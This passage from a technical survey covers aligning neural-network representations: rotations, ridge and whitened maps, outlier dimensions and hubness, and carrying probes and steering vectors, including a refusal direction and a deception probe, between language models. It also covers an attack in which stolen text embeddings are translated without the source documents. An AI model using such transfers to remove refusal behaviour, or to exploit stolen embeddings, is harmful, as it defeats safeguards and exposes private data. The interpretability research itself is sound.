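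These negative scores also make the failure look worse than it is. R² compares a map's predictions with the average activation in the test domain, which isn't available when the map is fitted on another domain. A control fitted to shuffled pairs from all nine domains, which can do little more than predict the overall average, scored −1.44. If the domains are about equally spread out, using one domain's average as every prediction in another would score about −3. The maps that scored −1.94 had therefore probably learned something that carried over between domains.

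Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether the relation is nonlinear, as Nakashole and Flauger had argued for word vectors. For each held-out prompt, they fitted a linear map on its nearest neighbours among the fitting prompts. With 25 to 400 neighbours, these local maps predicted worse than a single global map. With 800 to 1,600, they were about as good, and never reduced the normalised error by more than 0.02. Maps fitted on neighbours did predict better than maps fitted on the same number of random prompts, so there is some local structure, but too little to explain the failures in new domains.

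A map with a poor R² can still be useful, because most tools depend on only a few directions. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted affine maps between models' output layers on Wikipedia articles or film reviews and used them to classify news stories by topic. Several model pairs reached 79–87% accuracy, compared with 92–93% for maps fitted on the news data. At most 128 news examples closed most of the gap.

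*Thinking in Different Spaces* found a correlation of only −0.07 between R² and the success of an intervention. The intervention replaced a weaker model's activation with the mapped activation of a stronger one, or blended the two. On questions that only the stronger model had answered correctly, this corrected about 25% of the weaker model's answers. That figure is probably too high, since it uses the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths for each pair.

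### Carrying a tool or building it again

A developer who has to collect harmful and harmless prompts to fit the map may find it easier to use them to build a new refusal direction in the target model. Armstrong and colleagues compared the options using the same prompts. The version without labels uses the direction along which the target model's activations vary most.

| Tool and prompts | Carried | Built in target without labels | Built in target with labels |
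|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 prompts per class | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment, 10 reviews (difference from native) | −3.6 points | −22.3 | −12.7 |

Transferring the refusal direction from one model to another saves almost no work, because anyone who can sort 32 prompts into harmful and harmless already has all the labels needed to compute the direction directly in the second model. The successful transfer is still evidence that the two models implement refusal in a similar way.

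Carrying a direction over to the target is easier to justify when labels are hard to get and the concept isn't obvious from the target's activations. On ARC, a direction carried with 200 unlabelled questions was about as useful as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target. A deception probe might be a similar case, since collecting conversations in which a model could be lying is easier than establishing whether it is. But someone has to know what kind of conversation to collect, and the coverage score only helps to check that choice.

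### Training on different data

Language models usually share much of their training text because developers draw on the same web scrapes. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied the overlap between training sets. They trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture, including image classifiers and language models, on datasets that shared anything from none to all of their examples. In nearly all cases, CKA between the networks rose with the overlap.

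The training task matters as well. In another experiment, pairs of classifiers saw identical images of coloured shapes and digits but could be trained on different tasks, such as naming the shapes and naming the digits. CKA was higher for pairs whose tasks were more alike. However, none of these experiments involved fitting a rotation or transferring a tool.

Two networks can also differ because each learned from a limited, noisy sample. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, analyse two linear networks that learn the same rule from separate samples. Each has d inputs and n training examples. Write α = n/d, and let SNR be the variance of the rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise. The correlation between what the two networks learn is then

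ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) when α > 1

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) when α < 1

Reducing noise always raises the correlation, but adding data can lower it. With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.36 at α = 0.5, falls to zero at α = 1, and rises to 0.83 at α = 2 and 0.98 at α = 11. At α = 1, a network has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, so it also fits the noise, which differs between the two samples.

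Umar and Laio found a similar but shallower dip in image classifiers trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10. Replacing some labels with random ones made the classifiers less alike. Umar and Laio measured agreement between nearest neighbours, so it is uncertain whether a rotation would show the same effects. If the result extends to language models, those trained on far more tokens than they have parameters are probably past the dip, and more data should make them more alike.

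More training text may not help much with rare concepts. Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree less about the nearest neighbours of rare words, and that the loss of agreement is roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. A word a hundred times rarer would have about ten times the loss. The trend remained when they looked only at words that are a single token in every model, or only at one part of speech. A concept such as sabotaging one's own oversight may be rare enough in training text for this to matter, and extra fitting prompts cannot remove noise already in the models.

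Later training seems to do less damage. Armstrong and colleagues also transferred tools between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models. With the right fitting prompts, the TruthfulQA and sentiment tools recovered 93–101% of their native effect. Transfer was less reliable for ARC, at 61–92%.

### Concepts that only one model has learned

The extreme case of differing training data is a concept that the target model never learned. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks for such concepts with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, and reserves 5% of the crosscoder's features for concepts found in only one of the models. When applied to a Qwen model and a Llama model, this method found a Qwen feature that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and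 a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Llama can presumably still describe the party's positions, so it may lack only a direction that makes it adopt them.

If the target's activations don't vary with the concept at all, no choice of fitting prompts will help. The ridge map shrinks the tool to roughly zero, while the rotation returns a full-length vector in an arbitrary direction. Rescaling the ridge vector to a standard length enlarges the remaining noise and hides the near-zero length that signals the failure.

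Recording the length of a ridge-mapped vector before rescaling it is therefore useful. If the vector is short and coverage is low, the fit needs more prompts. If coverage is high but the vector is still much shorter than other well-covered directions after the same mapping, the target may lack the concept or encode it in a way that a linear map can't capture.

A similarity score such as CKA is a poor substitute for this check. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) simulated systems that compress many features into fewer dimensions. Two systems that shared only some of their features could have a higher CKA than two that shared all of them, if the second pair compressed its features more.

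## Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

A rotation can be poor even when the fitting data covers every direction a tool uses, because some directions affect the fit far more than others. The vectors in many models are *anisotropic*, meaning that a few directions hold most of their length or variance. They may share a large mean, so they all point roughly the same way, or they may vary much more along some axes than others. An *outlier dimension* is a single coordinate with far more extreme values than the rest.

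### How a few directions dominate the fit

The Procrustes fit maximises Σ yᵢ·(Rxᵢ), so directions along which both models vary a lot contribute most to the total. This does no harm if the spaces differ by an exact rotation, because one R is then right for every direction. If the spaces match only roughly, the best R fits the high-variance directions closely and may fit the low-variance ones badly.

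A shared mean is often the largest direction. For example, if the source points are (±1, 10), (0, 11) and (0, 9), and the target points are the same points shifted by (10, −10), every direction has the same meaning in both spaces, and the best rotation after centring is the identity. Without centring, the cross-product matrix has rows (2, 400) and (0, 2), and the fit rotates the plane by 89° to line up the two means. The damage is more limited in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the remaining variance is spread evenly, it affects only directions in the plane of the two means (after the correct rotation).

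Centring doesn't remove an outlier that varies from input to input. Suppose both models store a concept along their second axis, with a standard deviation of 1. The source's first axis is an outlier with a standard deviation of 100, and the target's first axis is unrelated to both source axes. On the fitting prompts, the outlier has a chance correlation of 0.05 with the concept. The cross-product matrix, divided by the number of pairs, then has rows (0, 0) and (5, 1). The rotation therefore sends the direction (0.98, 0.20), which is mostly outlier, to the target's concept axis. After rotation, the source's concept direction has a cosine of only 0.20 with that axis. A linear map fitted without a penalty maps the concept exactly, because it multiplies by the inverse of the source's covariance matrix.

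A rotation that avoids this problem still cannot stretch the space, as the threefold stretch example showed. These are separate problems, and some kinds of preprocessing solve only one of them.

### Word vectors in a narrow cone

Training can produce a large shared mean that has little to do with meaning. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that skip-gram vectors occupy a narrow cone. The algorithm gives each word two vectors, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour. It pulls a word's vector towards the neighbour vectors of words that occur near it and pushes it away from those of several randomly drawn words, called negative samples. Early in training, each push is about as strong as each pull but there are more pushes, so the two sets of vectors move to opposite sides of the space.

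When Mimno and Thompson raised the number of negative samples from 1 to 15, the average inner product between the skip-gram word vectors and their mean went up. That average equals the squared length of the mean. Vectors from GloVe, a similar algorithm without negative sampling, did not form a cone around their mean. Subtracting the mean from the skip-gram vectors barely changed their correlation with human judgements of word similarity, which went from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and from 0.556 to 0.575 on another.

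Two sets of skip-gram vectors trained on the same text can therefore have means of different lengths just because someone chose different settings. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?*, point out that this rules out an exact rotation. If an orthogonal W sends every source vector to its partner, it also sends the source mean x̄ to the target mean z̄, and so

‖z̄‖ = ‖Wx̄‖ = ‖x̄‖

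For the same reason, every word must have a vector of the same length as its translation's.

Centring all the vectors and scaling them to length one would meet both conditions, but each step can undo the other. Four points on a line at 3, −1, −1 and −1 have mean zero. Scaled to length one, they become 1, −1, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore alternate the two steps, which they call *iterative normalisation*:

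yᵢ = xᵢ / ‖xᵢ‖

xᵢ ← yᵢ − (y₁ + … + yₙ)/n

They prove that the vectors converge, though not always to a solution that meets both conditions. The four points on a line, for example, never reach such a solution, but the word vectors in their experiments always did.

They then fitted rotations from English to 39 other languages on dictionaries of 5,000 source words. The table gives the accuracy for four of these languages.

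| Preprocessing | Japanese | Chinese | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 32.5% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Centre, then scale to length one, once | 12.3% | 41.1% | 74.6% | 81.3% |
| Iterative normalisation, five rounds | 44.3% | 44.2% | 75.5% | 81.5% |

So most of the apparent failure for Japanese came from means and lengths, which anyone can correct without knowing any translations. The remaining gap to Spanish must have other causes.

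Zhang and colleagues also tried a linear method that can stretch the space. The same preprocessing raised this method's accuracy for Japanese from 14.6% to 56.3%. On unprocessed Hindi vectors, the method scored 5.0%, far below the rotation's 33.3%. The rotation's rigidity was therefore not the main problem either. Some of preprocessing's benefit may also come from the nearest-word search, since a large shared mean makes all the cosines similar.

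Meeting the two conditions isn't enough to make vectors useful. For example, giving half the words the vector e and the other half −e would meet both conditions but erase nearly all meaning. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked their English vectors on four tests of word similarity. One score fell by 0.2 points, and the other three rose by 0.3 to 4.3 points.

### Whiten, rotate, recolour

Iterative normalisation leaves the axes with unequal variances. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *Generalizing and Improving Bilingual Word Embedding Mappings with a Multi-Step Framework*, break linear maps into steps that deal with the variances explicitly. With C_X = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and C_Y = Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ for centred vectors, the first step *whitens* each space, which gives it the same variance in every direction:

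x̃ᵢ = C_X^(−1/2) xᵢ and ỹᵢ = C_Y^(−1/2) yᵢ

The second step fits a rotation to the whitened pairs:

Σ ỹᵢx̃ᵢᵀ = USVᵀ, R̃ = UVᵀ

The third *recolours* the result, which means restoring the variances that whitening removed. Using those of the target gives

W = C_Y^(1/2) R̃ C_X^(−1/2)

The mapped source vectors then have exactly the target's variance in every direction. In the stretched example, W recovers the threefold stretch without error.

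Whitening also makes the relation to an ordinary linear map clear. Without a penalty, the least-squares map is

M C_X⁻¹ = C_Y^(1/2) USVᵀ C_X^(−1/2)

which differs from W only in the factor S. The entries of S are correlations between matched axes of the two spaces, so they lie between 0 and 1. Least squares shrinks each axis according to how poorly it matches, while whiten–rotate–recolour keeps it at full size.

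One can also restore each space's own variances, which Artetxe and colleagues found best for most language pairs. By their formulas, whitening and recolouring then cancel, leaving a pure rotation that differs from the usual one only because it was fitted to whitened vectors. The table compares the options for translation from English, with every vector first scaled to length one and then centred.

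| Map | Italian | German | Finnish | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rotation | 39.3% | 41.9% | 30.6% | 31.4% |
| Whiten and rotate, no recolouring | 32.3% | 33.0% | 22.1% | 23.7% |
| Whiten, rotate, recolour with the target's variances | 38.0% | 36.6% | 26.3% | 28.8% |
| Rotation fitted on whitened vectors, used on the originals | 39.5% | 41.9% | 29.7% | 31.7% |

Whitening alone lowered scores by 7 to 9 points, so the variances contain information that helps to identify words. Recolouring with the target's variances was also worse than an ordinary rotation in all four languages, probably because recolouring enlarges source axes with little variance, many of which may be noise.

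Artetxe and colleagues gained another 2 to 5 points by multiplying the target's whitened axes by S, which reduces the influence of axes that match poorly. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (2018) multiplies both sides by the square root of S instead. Neither version suits a steering vector, because the target network works in its own coordinates, which can't be reweighted without changing the network. We can still multiply only the source side by S, and recolouring with the target's variances then gives the least-squares map.

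### Cones, rogue dimensions and massive activations

Researchers soon found similar geometry inside language models. Wagh and Singh credit Ethayarajh (2019) with describing narrow cones in BERT and GPT-2, and Gao and colleagues (2019) with linking them to how such models are trained. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) reported that one to three "rogue" dimensions often dominate the cosine similarities between a model's activations, and that these are often not the dimensions that matter most for its behaviour. Sun and colleagues (2024) described "massive activations", a few values that can be many thousands of times larger than typical ones and stay nearly constant across inputs.

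Anisotropic representations can still contain the information a tool needs. For unit vectors, the average cosine between pairs is almost exactly the squared length of their mean. An average cosine of 0.98 therefore leaves about 2% of the squared length to distinguish one input from another, which can be enough. In Wagh and Singh's experiments, averaged activations from the language model RoBERTa had an average cosine of 0.98, yet a probe on them classified the sentiment of film reviews with 87.7% accuracy.

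A probe on the internal states of their Mamba model still reached 79% on the same task, even though the average cosine between those states was above 0.999. A probe for ungrammatical sentences learned nothing from them. Wagh and Singh attribute that failure to the narrow cone, but the sentiment result suggests that the cone can't be the whole explanation. A high average cosine is a good reason to centre the vectors before fitting a map, but it is weak evidence about what information a probe can extract.

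Outlier dimensions are still common in recent models. In 7 of their 17 language models, Murphy and Brostow found late-layer activation coordinates that had more than ten times the median variance and dominated one of the main axes. Extreme values in these dimensions can also distort similarity scores. When they clipped activations at the 95th percentile, the average late-layer CKA between model families rose from 0.76 to 0.88.

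### Whitening helped, deleting outliers did not

Murphy and Brostow tested whether outliers or unequal variances explain why ridge maps reproduce the side effects of steering better than rotations. Their whitened map has the same form as W above, except that they first moved each covariance matrix C part of the way towards equal variances:

C′ = (1 − η)C + ησ̄²I

Here σ̄² is the average variance per coordinate. They chose η by testing on held-out words, and η = 1 gives the ordinary rotation.

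| Transfer and measure | Rotation | Whitened | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, late layers: correlation of side effects | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Language models, middle layers: correlation of side effects | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Into Qwen3-VL at equal strength: names the new object | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Into SDXL: draws the new object | 55% | 60% | 66% |

Whitening closed more than 80% of the gap between orthogonal alignment and ridge regression when mapping between language models, so most of ridge's advantage there came from rescaling. For SDXL, it closed slightly less than half of the gap.

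Deleting the ten largest directions from each model lowered the average cosine between the carried vector and the target's own vector by 0.016 in the middle layers, whereas whitening raised it by 0.095. The largest directions evidently helped to align the models. However, this test used Jacobian-lens vectors, which had outlier coordinates only in Gemma 3 models. It is therefore weak evidence about deleting outliers from ordinary activations, where outliers are more common and where most probes and steering vectors are applied.

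The test also makes two changes at once. Whitening stops high-variance directions from dominating the fit, and recolouring lets the map stretch the space. Fitting a rotation on whitened vectors and applying it to the original ones would separate the two effects, but Murphy and Brostow do not report this experiment. In the outlier example above, such a rotation raises the cosine for the concept from 0.20 to above 0.99 without stretching the space.

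The same method made word translation worse in 2018. Murphy and Brostow limited how much whitening could enlarge small axes, which may explain part of the difference. They also measured side effects across thousands of words, whereas a translation test depends only on which word is nearest.

### Two failures into Gemma

Results for probes are more mixed. Sadeghi and Becker repeated their probe transfers with a rotation fitted on the same neutral text as the ridge maps. In 10 of the 12 combinations of concept (truthfulness or sentiment) and model pair, the rotation did about as well as ridge, and the rotated probes kept 80–95% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes transferred to Gemma.

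| Probe carried into Gemma | Rotation | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from Llama | 57% | 86% |
| Sentiment, from Qwen | 76% | 91% |
| Truthfulness, from Llama | 89% | 89% |
| Truthfulness, from Qwen | 90% | 88% |

Among examples of the same class, the average variance per coordinate is between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma's activations and about 0.01 in Llama's. Sadeghi and Becker don't offer this difference as the cause. Scale alone can't be the cause, because multiplying all of Gemma's activations by one number would change neither the fitted rotation nor how well a probe separates the classes.

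Uneven variance could explain it, though. Suppose 1% of a probe's squared length falls on an axis with 10,000 times the variance of the concept's axis. That axis then adds about 100 times as much variance to the score as the concept does. Gemma seems to have directions like this. When reviews are scored along the difference between its average activations for positive and negative reviews, a randomly chosen positive review scores higher than a negative one only 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe that corrects for the variance within each class reaches 98%.

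The ridge map makes a similar correction. Since a probe w moves through the transpose of the map from target to source, the ridge version of the carried probe is

(C_Y + λI)⁻¹ Mw

which divides by the target's variance and so shrinks whatever falls on Gemma's largest axes. A rotation has no such step. The truthfulness probes passed through the same two rotations undamaged, so the rotations weren't useless in general. The errors for sentiment may simply have fallen on worse axes. Repeating the test with whitened vectors would show whether that is right.

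The cosine between a mapped vector and a native one can also be misleading in such a space. Sadeghi and Becker used ridge regression to map sentiment steering vectors into Gemma, where they had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector. The mapped vectors still had 72% and 70% of the native vector's steering effect, probably because most of the native vector's length lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with rotated vectors, so these results don't show how well those would work.

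### Choosing the preprocessing

Centring is almost always justified, because it loses nothing that a linear tool needs as long as the two means are kept. It leaves a steering vector unchanged and shifts a probe's threshold by a known amount. Both means should come from the same prompts, or the offset will include differences in subject matter. Tokens with massive activations are best left out of the fit, since they can contribute most of the variance. Murphy and Brostow do something similar for video models, dropping positions whose activation norm is more than four times the median.

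Multiplying all of a model's activations by one number is also harmless, but a steering vector's strength has to be chosen after it is transferred between models. Judging by the variances above, a vector rotated from Llama into Gemma at its original length would be roughly 600 to 800 times too short relative to the typical variation in Gemma's activations.

Scaling each activation to length one is more questionable. It suits word vectors, because translation compares them by cosine. Length also often has little effect on the next computation when a layer starts with RMSNorm, which rescales its input. But scaling to length one is nonlinear, so adding the same steering vector to a long and a short activation causes different changes after scaling. It is safer to scale the activations only while fitting the rotation, then apply the rotation to the original steering vector.

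Whether to whiten depends partly on the architecture. In a convolutional network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, one can rescale each channel and compensate in the next layer, so the channel variances are partly arbitrary. Murphy and Brostow use whitening to remove this arbitrariness. RMSNorm does not allow such rescaling, so in most language models the relative variances are a real property of the model, and a steering vector transferred after whitening must have the target model's variances restored.

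Whitening also needs a limit on how much it stretches low-variance axes. Without one, it stretches an axis with a ten-thousandth of the average variance, and any noise on it, a hundredfold relative to a typical axis. With η = 0.1, the factor is only about three. The limit also makes whitening possible when there are fewer pairs than dimensions and C has no inverse.

Deleting directions is the riskiest option because a deleted direction can't be restored, so one should first compute how much of the tool's squared length lies in the directions to be removed. Removing the smallest directions erases any concept stored along them, as the sentiment probe on BERT showed when Ding and colleagues deleted its low-variance components. The removal can still look beneficial on average. When Hoy and colleagues kept only the 256 highest-variance directions in each astronomical survey, the overlap between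 neighbour lists after a ridge map rose from 4.2% to 5.0%.

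## Hubness and matching without paired examples

Word translation uses nearest-neighbour search to pick each translation. When there is no dictionary, it also uses this search to find the word pairs needed to fit the orthogonal map. Hubness, the tendency of a few points to be the nearest neighbours of many others, makes both searches less reliable.

### Why hubs arise

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, so they measured hubness by the skewness of the counts, which is near zero when the counts are distributed symmetrically and large when a few points, called hubs, have very high counts. For 10,000 points from a Gaussian distribution and k = 5, the skewness was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. The hubs were the points closest to the mean.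 The rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean was −0.05 in 3 dimensions and −0.87 in 100.

The squared distance from a query x to a candidate y shows why:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y

The squared distance from a query q to a candidate x is ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2q·x. The first term is the same for every candidate. The second doesn't depend on the query, so a candidate with a short vector has an advantage in every search. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the second term has variance 2d and the third has variance 4d for a typical query, so a third of the variation in squared distance is unrelated to the query. That share is the same in any number of dimensions. In 3 dimensions, however, a query has very close neighbours, and small differences in length hardly matter. In 100 dimensions, even the nearest of 10,000 points is roughly three-quarters as far away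 as a typical one, so differences in length often determine which point is nearest.

Centring the vectors and comparing them by cosine removes this cause, and Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs for Gaussian data under cosine. Real data forms clusters, though, and points near the centre of a cluster tend to become hubs within it. Across 50 real datasets, skewness correlated more strongly with an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively fills (0.80) than with the number of coordinates (0.62). A residual stream with 4,096 coordinates may therefore have fewer hubs than its width suggests.

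### Least squares makes hubs worse

Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, looked up the 20 nearest Italian words for each of 1,500 English test words. When they used the vectors of the correct Italian translations as queries, no Italian word appeared in more than 11 lists. With English vectors mapped by least squares, the maximum rose to 57, or 40 with a ridge penalty. Many of the hubs were rare strings with little meaning, such as the date 11/09/2002, which was returned as the translation of *backwardness*.

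In *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) traced the increase to shrinkage. They proved that the mapped training vectors' largest variance along any direction is at most the targets' largest variance, even without a penalty. The queries therefore tend to lie too close to the origin, where the nearest target vectors are short ones. Suppose the right translation is at (10, 0) and another word is at (3, 3). If the map shrinks a query from (10, 0) to (3, 0), the query is 7 units from the right word and 3 from the other.

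To fix this, Shigeto and colleagues mapped the target words into the source space, so that the candidates shrink instead of the queries. From French to English, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 36.6%, and the skewness of the counts fell from 68 to 2.6. These figures exaggerate the problem for cosine search, because they searched by Euclidean distance. In the small example, cosine picks the right word despite the shrinkage. But least squares also shrinks some directions more than others, which changes angles and can presumably create hubs under cosine too.

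A rotation shrinks nothing, so it avoids this cause. Some hubs remain, because they were already in the target space.

### Inverted softmax and CSLS

Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, corrected for hubs by reversing the question. Instead of asking which target word is closest to a source word, they asked how strongly each target word favours that source word over all others:

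score(x, y) = exp(β cos(Wx, y)) / Σ exp(β cos(Wx′, y))

The sum runs over a sample of source words x′. The parameter β sets how much small differences in cosine affect the score, and is chosen using known pairs. A hub has a high cosine with many source words, so the denominator of its score is large and the score is low. In English-to-Italian translation, this scoring method raised the accuracy of a rotation from 36.9% to 41.7%.

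Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, introduced the correction that became standard, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y)

Here r_T(Wx) is the mapped source word's average cosine with its K nearest target words, and r_S(y) is the target word's average cosine with its K nearest mapped source words. They used K = 10 and got similar results with 5 or 50.

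The table gives invented cosines for three English and three Italian words, with the CSLS score for K = 2 in brackets.

| | *gatto* (cat) | *cane* (dog) | *dio* (god) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* | 0.6 (0.15) | 0.2 (−0.65) | 0.7 (0.00) |
| *dog* | 0.2 (−0.65) | 0.6 (0.15) | 0.7 (0.00) |
| *god* | 0.1 (−0.65) | 0.1 (−0.65) | 0.8 (0.40) |

All three source words have their highest cosine with *dio*. Its two highest cosines average 0.75, compared with 0.40 for *gatto*. For *cat*, r_T is 0.65, so the score of *dio* is 1.4 − 0.65 − 0.75 = 0, while the score of *gatto* is 1.2 − 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.15. CSLS therefore translates *cat* and *dog* correctly and still matches *god* to *dio*. The term r_T is the same for every candidate translation of a given source word, so it cannot change which candidate scores highest. It matters when the search runs from target to source, as in the matching procedure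 below.

With rotations fitted on known word pairs, CSLS raised word translation accuracy for every language pair that Conneau and colleagues tested, usually by four to seven percentage points. Accuracy rose more, from 53.5% to 69.5%, when the task was to find the English translation of an Italian sentence among 200,000 candidates.

### Finding the pairs without a dictionary

One might hope to find the pairs by aligning the main axes of the two spaces in order of their variance, but each axis can point either way, which leaves 2³⁰⁰ possibilities in 300 dimensions. Conneau and colleagues tried matching these overall statistics and failed. The method they built around CSLS works as follows instead:

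1. A small network, the discriminator, trains to distinguish mapped source vectors from real target vectors, while the map W trains to make this impossible. After each update, W ← (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W pulls the map back towards a rotation. With β = 0.01, the rule enlarges stretch factors slightly below one and reduces those above it.
2. Among frequent words, the method keeps the pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours under CSLS.
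3. A Procrustes fit on these pairs gives a new rotation, which gives a new list of pairs, and so on. Most of the gain comes in the first round.

To choose between runs without a dictionary, "Word Translation Without Parallel Data" computed the average cosine similarity between the 10,000 most frequent source words and their predicted translations. This average was a good guide to translation accuracy.

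The procedure can also fail completely, as the near-zero scores for distant languages showed. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, using VecMap, the 2018 self-learning method by Artetxe and colleagues, which has no discriminator. VecMap sorts each word's similarities to all other words in the same language, which a rotation doesn't change, and pairs words across languages whose sorted lists look alike. It then alternates between Procrustes and CSLS, ignoring a random share of the similarities in each round to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

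Li and colleagues replaced VecMap's starting list of word pairs with a small human dictionary of 74 to 154 pairs. That was enough for the same loop to succeed in all eight directions between English and Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai. Accuracy from English to Vietnamese rose from 0.7% to 47.1%, so the earlier failure came from the starting list rather than the loop.

They also started the loop from lists of varying quality. It failed when the quality was below a threshold and reached high accuracy above it, probably because correct pairs all fit the same rotation, while the contributions of wrong pairs partly cancel in the cross-product matrix. With enough correct pairs, the fitted rotation produces more of them in the next round, but with too few, the rotation is close to arbitrary and the next list is no better.

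To make the first round easier, they reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions, ran VecMap, and used its translations of the 4,000 most frequent words as the starting list for 100 dimensions, then 200 and 300. They also deleted the direction with the most variance, which accounted for 97% of the variance in Japanese and about 6% in Spanish. Accuracy when translating from English reached 37% for Chinese, 49% for Japanese, 48% for Vietnamese and 22% for Thai, close to the accuracy achieved with the human dictionaries. Vietnamese needed both steps, while Chinese and Japanese needed only the deletion.

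Even when the loop succeeds, it can match groups of words correctly but confuse the words within them. Patra and colleagues report that a method without pairs translated *aunt* as "grandmother" and *Uruguay* as "Argentina". On an artificial dataset of two large clusters containing smaller ones, the method found the right map in only half the runs. In the other half, it aligned the large clusters but mismatched the small ones.

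### What remains of the problem between two networks

When shared prompts are used as pairs, transferring a probe or steering vector between two language models involves no nearest-neighbour search, so hubness can't degrade the transferred probe or vector.

Language models do have hubs, though. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) measured them in five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, treating a model's ten most probable next tokens as the neighbours of a text. In every model, at least one token was a neighbour of more than 10,000 of the 50,000 texts in each dataset. These hubs are harmless because they are common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, which are often the right prediction. On one dataset, Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not.

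Nielsen and colleagues also compared texts by their last-token activations, and tokens by their output vectors. These comparisons generally did produce harmful hubs, and the researchers recommend using them only with a correction for hubness. This matters for several measurements used to compare networks.

Hubness could also affect the matching of sparse autoencoder features by cosine. A feature near the average direction of one dictionary could be the best match for many unrelated features of another. How much this can distort the result depends on the cosine threshold for a match. If two features each have a cosine of c with a third, their cosine with each other is at least 2c² − 1. For c = 0.9 that is 0.62, so features that share a partner must be fairly similar. For c = 0.7 it is slightly below zero, so they may be perpendicular. One-to-one matching, which Paulo and Belrose used, avoids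 the problem by letting each feature serve as a partner only once. With other matching methods, counting how often each feature is chosen can help detect hubs.

Hubs can also inflate scores based on shared nearest neighbours. Suppose a study uses 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours per input, and the same 20 inputs each appear in 30% of the neighbour lists in both models. Even if the lists are otherwise unrelated, the two models' lists for an input share 20 × 0.3² = 1.8 of these hubs on average, an overlap of 18%. Shuffling the inputs of one model, as Gröger and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal this, because the hubs would no longer coincide and the overlap would fall to about 1%. Sharing hubs is a real similarity between the models, but it only shows that they agree on which inputs are central, and is weak evidence that they treat the same inputs as alike.

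Some studies judge a map by whether the mapped activation is closer to the right activation than to any other. Hubs lower this score, and shrinkage can make a ridge map look less useful for steering than it is. This may partly explain why Gabriel and colleagues found that rotations beat unconstrained maps at the final layer, but the small number of texts used to fit the maps is at least as likely a cause.

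### Text embeddings without shared inputs

Sometimes there are no shared inputs. For example, an attacker might steal a database of text embeddings, each a single vector that summarises a document, without having the documents or the model that produced the vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that the vectors can still be translated into the space of a known model.

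Their method, vec2vec, uses nonlinear networks to translate vectors between the two models through a shared space. As in word translation, training against discriminators pushes the translated vectors to resemble real ones. Further penalties discourage changes to a vector when it is translated to the other space and back, and changes to the inner products between vectors when they are translated. Jha and colleagues trained it on two sets of a million passages with no passage in common. They then checked whether each translated vector was closest to its correct match among about 8,000 candidates.

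| Models | No translation | Questions and Wikipedia answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |

The vectors compared in the first row match without translation, so that row doesn't test it. GTE, Stella and E5 all build on the language model BERT and presumably inherited its coordinates. The other 14 combinations reach an impressive 82–100% on the kind of text used for training, but training was unstable and these figures come from the best of several runs.

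The last row also shows that an average cosine can be misleading. Between the first and last kinds of text, the average cosine with the correct vector only fell from 0.83 to 0.82, but accuracy fell from 84% to 1%. Medical records are probably so similar that a vector can be close to the right one and even closer to hundreds of others.

Because vec2vec is nonlinear, its success isn't direct evidence that a rotation can align the representations. A successor, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear maps, and Syrota and colleagues list it among the methods that fit an orthogonal map.

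### When the match is unique

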